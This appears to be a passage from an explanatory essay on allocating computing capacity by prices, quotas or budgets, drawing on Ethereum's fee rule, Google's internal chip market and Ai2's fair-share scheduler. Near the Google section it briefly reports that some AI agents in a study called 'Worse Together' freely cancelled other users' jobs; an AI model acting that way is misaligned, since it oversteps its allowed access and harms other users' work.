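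Weitzman objected that an earlier version of Pizer and Prest's model relies on too strong an assumption, that the regulator and the firms each act on correct expectations about the other. If the unit that is busy twice borrows 4 thousand hours expecting an increase that never comes, it has only 28 thousand left on the second day and loses 80 thousand credits, twice what an expiring quota would lose with no revision. A case A unit with average needs that believes a false rumour that it will lose 8 thousand hours tomorrow will save 4 thousand today. It then has too little compute today and too much tomorrow, which loses 40 thousand credits. At a posted price, a rumour about tomorrow gives a unit no reason to change what it buys today, as long as its work can't wait.

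An organisation can meet these conditions more easily than a government, because it can publish the formula it will use to revise quotas and let its agents consult that formula. But it also has to keep its promises. After OpenAI reportedly fell short of its promise to the Superalignment team, other teams there would have had reason to use their hours early instead of saving them.

### Ethereum's self-adjusting price

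Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared ledger and run programs on it. Its fee rule is a working example of a price for computing capacity that revises itself. Users pay to have their transactions included in blocks, which have 12-second slots, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s 2026 roadmap includes this validator risk that’s bigger than you think*. The network measures the work each transaction requires in units called gas. Ndiaye, in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls*, gives the formula for the minimum price of gas, or base fee:

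pₜ = pₜ₋₁ × [1 + (qₜ₋₁ − T)/(8T)].

Here qₜ₋₁ is the gas used in the previous block and T is the target. A block can hold up to 2T, so a full block raises the next price by 12.5 percent, an empty one lowers it by 12.5 percent, and a block exactly on target leaves it unchanged. The price doubles after six full blocks, or about 72 seconds. Ndiaye writes that doubling takes eight, but after eight the price is 2.57 times as high.

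Ndiaye's target of 15 million gas is also out of date. The maximum has since doubled from 30 million to 60 million (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), so the target is now 30 million. The last increase took effect on November 25, 2025, once more than half of the validators, who check transactions and add blocks, signalled approval (The Block, *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*). The maximum was still 60 million a year later, when *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it could rise to as much as 200 million.

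Beiko (2026) reported in *Soldøgn Interop Recap* that developers had agreed on a limit of at least 200 million after an upgrade called Glamsterdam. According to Chowdhary (2026) in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, a test network will move to 200 million on December 15, but the main network has no date yet. The fee changes by the same percentages at any limit.

Within a single block, the base fee is a posted price with a ceiling on use. Over longer periods the rule works more like a quota, because use can't stay above the target for long. Ten minutes of full blocks would multiply the price by about 360.

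A compute allocator that copied the rule exactly would need to keep half its chips free on average to absorb bursts. It could fill the free chips with low-priority jobs that it can stop at any time, or set the target closer to capacity and accept more rationing. It would also have to revise the price often. If both case A units become busy when the price is 36, the clearing price rises to 46, and Ethereum's formula takes nine revisions to get halfway there. Nine revisions take under two minutes on Ethereum, but would take more than a week if the allocator revised the price daily, and by then the units' needs may have changed again.

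Frequent revisions don't help if users react too strongly to each change. Ndiaye cites an estimate that a 1 percent rise in Ethereum's fee reduces demand for the next block by about 12.6 percent. If demand is 10 percent above target, Ethereum's formula raises the fee by 1.25 percent, which pushes demand about 6 percent below target. The fee then falls, and the swings gradually die out. If a 1 percent rise reduced demand by more than 16 percent, the swings would grow instead. An allocator whose agents all change their demand at about the same price would have to adjust that price in smaller steps.

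### Why Ethereum and Bitcoin differ

Bitcoin limits the size of each block and lets users bid for space, with no base fee. Ndiaye uses Weitzman's comparison to explain why the two networks chose differently, and models the choice as a bargain between designers who want to maximise welfare and validators who want profit.

This model favours a price when demand is uncertain and users respond strongly to the fee. Ethereum's users are more responsive because the network has many different uses and faster blocks. Ethereum's cost of processing another transaction has also been nearly constant since it stopped choosing validators by how much computing power they use. Bitcoin still chooses them this way, so its costs tend to rise when demand does. This correlation favours a quantity limit, as it does for a compute unit that is busy when everyone else is.

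A volatile currency also favours a limit, because a fee fixed in the network's own coins can become too expensive when their value rises. Decentralisation does too, because validators with little bargaining power can't easily resist the designers' limit. Ndiaye describes Ethereum as arguably less decentralised than Bitcoin.

Ndiaye's printed formula for the advantage of a price has the wrong sign for this problem. With B″ as the slope of the users' marginal benefit and C″ as the slope of marginal cost, it is proportional to

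B″/C″² + 1/C″.

In case A, B″ is −2 and C″ is 0.5, so the formula gives −6, which would favour a quota. In case B the result is positive, which would favour a price. Both results are wrong for users, because the formula fits Weitzman's original problem with producers. The condition printed just below it is the correct one for users, and it says that a price is better when the benefit curve is steeper than the cost curve.

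In Weitzman's model, the slopes determine whether a price or a quota is better, and uncertainty about demand only increases the advantage of the better rule. This contradicts Ndiaye's further claim that a price is better whenever demand is more uncertain than cost.

A price is not always better than a quota when users are responsive. Their marginal value curve is flat, so a price is better only if the marginal opportunity cost curve is even flatter. That may be true of Ethereum, if another transaction costs validators almost nothing extra, but it is unlikely on a crowded GPU cluster.

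An organisation that can impose its own rule doesn't face anything close to bargaining with validators, but it can face something like an unstable currency. If an allocator doubles the credits it issues and leaves its posted price unchanged, units have enough credits for twice as much compute, although the cluster is no larger. A market-clearing price would rise to offset the extra credits.

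## What happened when Google and Ai2 changed their rules

Google's internal market for AI chips, Quota Marketplace, is subject to this kind of inflation because each division issues its own credits. The market replaced fixed allocations for part of Google's chip fleet. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, also replaced its fixed limits, but it uses budgets of GPU time without prices. Both organisations allocate compute to teams of people, so their experience is only indirect evidence about AI agents.

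### How Google's market works

Under the old system, each division had a fixed pool of chips, and administrators decided every quarter or half-year how many each pool and team would get. A team that needed more between those decisions had to ask an administrator, who had to take the chips from somebody else. According to Sivan and colleagues, the market now allocates several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of Google's AI fleet, and has several thousand users a day. It handles training jobs, which tolerate interruptions much better than models that serve customers.

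Google hands out purchasing power in two steps. Company administrators give each division a market weight, which fixes how much it can spend per hour in a common currency. The division then issues its own credits to its teams as a steady income. If a division with a weight of 600 issues 300 credits an hour, each credit is worth 2 in the common currency. If it issues 600, each is worth 1. A division therefore can't get more chips by issuing more credits.

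Engineers start jobs as they did before and rank them by priority in their team's queue. A program works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost, and turns the total into a bid for each type of chip. The bid is the number of credits the team is willing to spend in that round. Engineers can set a maximum price for a job, and a dashboard shows them current prices, several months of past prices and their team's balance. Most engineers keep the default settings except when prices are volatile.

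In each round a team gets all the chips it wants or as many as its bid will buy, whichever is fewer:

chips received = min(d, b/p),

where d is the number of chips wanted, b is the bid and p is the price. The market looks for the lowest price at which the teams don't want more chips than there are.

Some divisions also own chips they bought earlier. A division uses these for free, buys the rest on the shared market, and charges its teams a blended price that just covers its market purchases. If it owns s chips and buys z more at the market price p*, its teams pay p* × z/(s + z) per chip.

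Suppose the shared market has 100 chips. The Research division owns none, while the Products division owns 40. The market clears at a price of 2.

| Team | Chips wanted | Bid in credits | Price per chip | Chips received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (Research) | 80 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Speech (Research) | 10 | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Maps (Products) | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Ads (Products) | 60 | 30 | 1 | 30 |

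Research buys 60 chips and Products buys 40, which uses up the shared supply. Products pays 80 credits for its 40 chips and spreads the cost over the 80 chips its teams use. Speech can afford 30 chips but takes only 10 and keeps the remaining credits.

If Speech wants 50 chips and still bids 60 credits, the market price rises to 2.4 credits per chip and Speech gets 25. Of its 15 extra chips, about 8 come from Vision, 4 from Maps and 2.5 from Ads. No administrator has to decide who gives them up. When Google takes chips out of the market to serve customers, the loss spreads across the teams in a similar way.

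Google's teams can save credits for when they need them more, because the credits don't expire overnight. This keeps the market from working like a quota, as it would if teams always spent their whole income at once.

### Why Google hands out credits instead of chips

A company could skip the market and give each team a share of every chip type in proportion to its priority. Deng, Fikioris and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* that this wastes a team's share of any chip it can't use, and that administrators have to recalculate all the shares whenever supply or demand changes. With credits, administrators only have to set one priority per team, and prices adjust to the scarcity of each chip type.

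Deng and colleagues' model also covers jobs that can run on several kinds of chip. For example, some jobs must run in North America because their data is stored there, while others can run anywhere. A flexible job pays the lowest price across all regions, and a job tied to one region pays at least that much. They prove that prices meeting all these conditions always exist, and that a given team gets the same chips under any such set of prices. Google runs a simplified version of this market. Deng and colleagues say its method for handling substitution between chips is simple and has no theoretical guarantees.

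Another option is to give each team a budget of chip-hour credits and let it choose when to spend them. Suppose ten teams share ten chips for ten weeks, and one team needs all ten chips in the first week and none afterwards. If all ten teams ask for chips in the first week and have equal claims, that team gets one chip that week, a tenth of its fair share over the ten weeks. With credits, it could spend its whole budget in the first week and get all ten chips. The other teams could wait and still get their full shares in the remaining nine weeks.

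Chip-hours also don't measure how urgent a request is. If two teams both ask for every chip in both of two weeks, a system that relies only on the requests will split the chips equally each week. But if one team's work is urgent in the first week and the other's in the second, each could do almost twice as much valuable work by taking all the chips in its urgent week. Sivan and colleagues prove that no chip-hour system can always avoid such losses, even if teams report their needs strategically, whereas their market can. The proof assumes that teams forecast their needs and future prices well, and that no team is large enough to move the price. The forecasting assumption would fit poorly for the AI agents that misjudged their own token use.

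Sivan and colleagues also stress that credits, unlike chips, are not zero-sum, because an administrator can give one team more without taking any from the others. But what the credits buy is still zero-sum. Suppose Research has a weight of 160 an hour and gives Vision 100 credits and Speech 60. If the administrator raises Speech's income to 100, Vision still gets 100 credits, but each buys a fifth less. Credits save the administrator from negotiating over whose chips to take, but they also make the loss harder for Vision to see.

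### Fuller pools and faster uptake

To measure the market's effect, Sivan and colleagues compared it with a static pool of the same popular chip type. Each pool held hundreds of thousands of chips. On average, 93 percent of the chips in the market had a job assigned, compared with 75 percent in the static pool. The researchers also separated jobs that ran under a team's allocation from opportunistic ones, which use whatever chips are free.

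| Average share of chips | Static pool | Quota Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised jobs | 41.5% | 87.3% |
| Opportunistic jobs | 33.5% | 5.67% |
| No job | 25% | 7% |

The share of chips running prioritised jobs is more than twice as high in the market as in static pools, but part of this difference comes from how each system grants quota. In a static pool, a team that has used up its allocation can run even its most important job only opportunistically. The market grants new quotas every minute, so nearly any job a team can pay for counts as prioritised. The drop in empty chips does not depend on which jobs count as prioritised. Static pools leave chips empty partly because one division's spare chips are often hard for another to use, even opportunistically.

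New chips also filled up faster in the market than in the static pool. Over ten weeks, both pools received batches of a new type of chip at the same time. The number of occupied chips closely followed the number available in the market, even when supply jumped, but lagged far behind in the static pool. Google had not announced the new chips' locations to the market's users, who found them because of their low prices.

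In another case, Google added a chip type that could partly replace an older one. It was very cheap at first because teams had to adapt their code to use it. Engineers told each other about the low price by chat and email, and it rose roughly exponentially until it nearly matched the older chip's.

An experimental market at Google had produced a similar shift years earlier. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely et al., 2009) describes auctions, held about once a week, in which users named the bundle of resources they wanted and the most they would pay. Google set higher starting prices for busier pools, and prices then rose until the market cleared. Users moved from crowded pools to emptier ones, although some paid large premiums to stay because moving their jobs would have taken too much engineering work.

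The new market also uses chips that Google previously had to hold in reserve. The company keeps spare chips for surges in customer demand, and new chips often arrive days or weeks before the division that ordered them is due to take them over. Google can lend both the spare and the new chips to the market because the market can return them within minutes. Over ten weeks, these loans always added at least about 25 percent to the market's capacity. They depend on teams accepting that their quotas aren't guaranteed, which a price alone would not achieve.

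The market's flexibility also has drawbacks. The market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than static pools do. It sets one worldwide price for each chip type, because separate markets for each location had too few participants and their prices swung widely. As a result, in about 10 percent of cases a team has enough quota but the location it needs is full. In about 1 percent of cases, enough chips are free but they don't form the connected block that the job requires. Scheduling delays also left 1.3 percent of capacity unoccupied, and Google has recovered some of it by speeding up the system.

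### Limits on credits, and ways around them

Google's main protection against teams that save up credits and then outbid everyone else is a limit on how fast they can spend. A team may bid an amount only if it could keep spending at that rate for the next 120 minutes. Suppose a team earns 10 credits a minute and has saved 1,200. If its future income counts, it can bid at most 20 a minute, since its savings will cover the extra 10 for two hours. The system updates teams' balances every five minutes, and the rule also keeps bids steady between updates.

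With savings of 12,000, the same team could bid 110 a minute under this rule alone. A second setting, income leverage, caps the team's bid at a multiple of its income, so a multiple of 3 would limit it to 30 a minute. In the earlier example, a case B unit saved for four slow days and took 64 thousand GPU-hours on the fifth. A multiple of 1.5 would have limited it to 48 thousand if the price had stayed steady. That is still more than the ideal 36 thousand, but it would have harmed the other units much less.

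Sivan and colleagues describe a way to cheat that these limits don't fully prevent. Suppose a division with a weight of 1,000 an hour issues 1,000 credits an hour, each worth 1 in the common currency, and its teams save 10,000 of them. If the division then issues only 100 credits an hour, each credit becomes worth 10, and the value of the savings rises from ten hours of the division's purchasing power to a hundred.

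Google could value each credit at the exchange rate when the division issued it, but then a team's credits would be worth different amounts. It could instead reduce teams' savings whenever their division's currency rises in value. Sivan and colleagues expect this would cause confusion and complaints from teams that lost credits through no choice of their own, and they consider the problem unsolved.

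A team can also raise the price for others without paying for the extra demand. The market counts a job's bid as soon as the job joins the queue, but charges the team only for chips the job occupies. In the worked example, suppose the extra 40 chips Speech requests are for a job that can't start, perhaps because it needs every chip at one site. The price still rises from 2 to 2.4 and the other teams still lose 15 chips, but Speech pays only for the 10 chips it uses.

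Charging teams for all the chips they are allocated, used or not, would discourage this, but it would also penalise teams whose jobs the scheduler failed to start. Another remedy is to charge each job for the value of the work it displaces, the same principle as in Dasgupta and colleagues' pollution charge. A small job that displaced nothing would be almost free. However, every job would then have its own price, which engineers would find much harder to understand than one price per chip type.

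For now, Google relies partly on a policy that forbids employees from deliberately disrupting each other's work. A system that allocates compute among AI agents would have to enforce such a policy in software, because some of the agents in *Worse Together* freely cancelled other users' jobs.

Google's divisions pay for their market weights with real money that they could have spent on staff or other equipment. Individual teams don't pay real money, so their only reason to save credits is to buy chips later.

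### From credits to top-down allocation at Google's AI labs

Google Brain, an AI research lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, had its own credit market. Two former Brain researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, told Bloomberg in *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that each researcher received credits to buy chips, at a price that moved with demand. Goldie recalled that some pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Such trades make good use of chips because they move credits to whoever has work ready to run.

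They were harder to arrange for a very large job. David Luan, who led Google's work on language models for a year, says in the interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. Luan thinks this is why Google's researchers couldn't gather enough support to scale up language models, although one colleague was already planning a trillion-parameter model.

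Luan's complaint is mainly about the budgets. Researchers can see from the price what chips are worth to others, but a researcher with one person's credits can't outbid twenty people, however valuable the job is, even at an ideal clearing price. Brain could have kept the price and given the large project more credits, as Google can now do by raising a division's market weight, but someone senior would have had to decide in advance that the project deserved them.

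Since the merger, allocation has become more top-down, and the former employees' complaints have changed accordingly. Google still has a pool of chips for individual researchers, but Dai said it shrinks when the company is training large models. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, and some people abandoned their work.

Dai also said that researchers who want more compute now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because leaders find such requests easier to justify. Quotas usually encourage researchers to exaggerate their needs, but here they may report their needs honestly and instead change their work to suit what the allocator can evaluate. A measure of how well the chips match the approved projects would not show what is lost, because researchers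 never request compute for the projects they passed over.

Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for balancing the needs of current customers with long-term research. The critics are also unrepresentative, because researchers who got what they needed had less reason to leave or complain. Dai left after concluding that Google would not give him enough compute for a visual reasoning project, while Goldie turned down an offer of more compute to stay. Both went on to found companies.

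### Parked jobs and inflated priorities at Ai2

Ai2 has thousands of GPUs in clusters of 88 to 1,024, shared by about 150 researchers. At any moment, their outstanding requests total two to three times the number of GPUs available. Under the old rules, described in Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026), each team could protect its jobs from interruption on up to a set number of GPUs at once. Beyond that limit, it could run jobs on idle GPUs, but the scheduler could stop them. Each job also had a priority level.

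Some researchers began to hoard GPUs by running jobs that did nothing, because new jobs took so long to start that nobody could debug a problem while it was happening. A team faced no penalty for these idle jobs as long as it stayed under its limit, but if it released the GPUs, it would have to wait in the queue the next time it needed them.

Priorities failed for a similar reason. Users gave up nothing by marking a job as high priority, and eventually every job that ran had the highest label. Lower-priority jobs got no GPU time, and the label no longer helped the scheduler choose among the rest. In an earlier description of its computing platform, Ai2 had expected low-priority jobs to use idle machines. A setup guide for Ai2's staff includes an example command with the priority already set to high.

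Protected jobs also caused trouble for the engineers who maintained the clusters. They spent most of their support time negotiating with researchers to shut down jobs on machines that needed repair.

Ai2 first tried to control priorities more tightly. It then gave important projects exclusive use of certain GPUs, which made the owners careful with them but left GPUs idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run. Ai2 came to see the situation as a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest together spoil a shared resource.

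The new system gives projects a share of GPU time instead of particular GPUs. Leaders decide how much to invest in each line of research, and managers at each level divide their share among the projects and people below them. They set these shares before the jobs exist, on the grounds that leaders can debate which research matters most even though nobody can forecast how much compute an experiment will lead to. Ai2 says this has turned arguments over individual jobs into an open budgeting process.

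The scheduler then uses these budgets to decide which jobs to run, by a method called fair-share. NSC, a Swedish supercomputing centre that uses it, explains that a job's priority depends on how much its project has run recently compared with its allocated time. Suppose one project is allocated 60 percent of the GPU time and another 40 percent. If the first has been using 70 percent, the scheduler favours the second until the balance is restored. Ai2 combines fair-share with time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the GPUs, whereas NSC never stops a running job to make way for a more important one.

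Budgets remove much of the reason to hold machines with an idle job, because the job's hours count against its project and push the project's later jobs down the queue. A time budget works like a price in this respect, since a project that uses an hour now gives up some of its claim on later hours. Projects can also no longer get more than their share by inflating priority labels.

But the size of that sacrifice doesn't depend on how badly others need the GPUs. If a budget counts every hour alike, an hour on a quiet weekend uses as much of it as an hour before a conference deadline, when the queue is longest. Sivan and colleagues object to chip-hours for this reason. A clearing price would be lower at the weekend, which would give projects a reason to wait.

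### What the occupancy figures can show

Google did not assign teams or jobs to its two pools at random, so some of the 18-point difference in occupancy may come from the kind of work in each pool, even though the pools were similar in size and held the same type of chip. The market's quotas aren't guaranteed, which suits exploratory work and jobs with flexible deadlines, and such jobs make it easier to keep a pool full. A team that needs a certain number of chips at a certain time has more reason to stay in a static pool and keep some spare. The faster uptake of new chips is somewhat stronger evidence, because both pools received theirs at the same time, but it may also partly reflect differences between the pools' users.

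Google also began sharing chips across divisions and revising allocations every minute when it introduced prices. Those two changes could have filled many of the empty chips without prices. Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, reports in *No Idle GPUs* that it raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points without relying on prices. It kept reserved quotas for critical work, let a shared queue borrow idle GPUs, and interrupted the borrowers when the owners wanted their GPUs back. The two companies' gains aren't directly comparable, because utilisation isn't the same measure as occupancy and Runway's clusters may have started out emptier than Google's. But Runway's experience shows that an organisation can use far more of its capacity while keeping quotas.

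Occupancy also counts worthless work the same as valuable work. Ai2 defines it as the share of available time assigned to a job, so a job that sits idle counts in full. Measuring how hard the chips are working doesn't solve this, because users can keep them busy with useless work. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation. The users added infinite loops to their code to keep utilisation high.

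A cluster can be full of genuine jobs and still waste much of its value. This happens in case A when two units share 64 thousand GPU-hours a day under equal quotas. An occupancy report would not show the waste, because the cluster would be equally full under a clearing price.

Google's figures for prioritised jobs come closer to measuring value, since teams have to win chips for those jobs with credits that administrators gave out according to the importance of each team's work. But if the administrators misjudged, the market will allocate too many chips to the wrong teams, and their jobs will still count as prioritised. Brain's market had a price and presumably kept its chips busy, but according to Luan it still hindered the most important project.

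Neither organisation's change is a clean test of Weitzman's rule. He compared a price fixed in advance, which lets total use vary, with a fixed quantity. Both new systems grant users a budget and let them choose when to use it, and Ai2's has no price. In Google's market, the price in each round divides an already fixed supply, so the market could succeed whether the opportunity cost curve for compute was steep or flat. The slopes matter more when a Google division decides how much purchasing power to buy with real money, because Google could respond by buying more or fewer chips, but the occupancy figures don't measure that decision.
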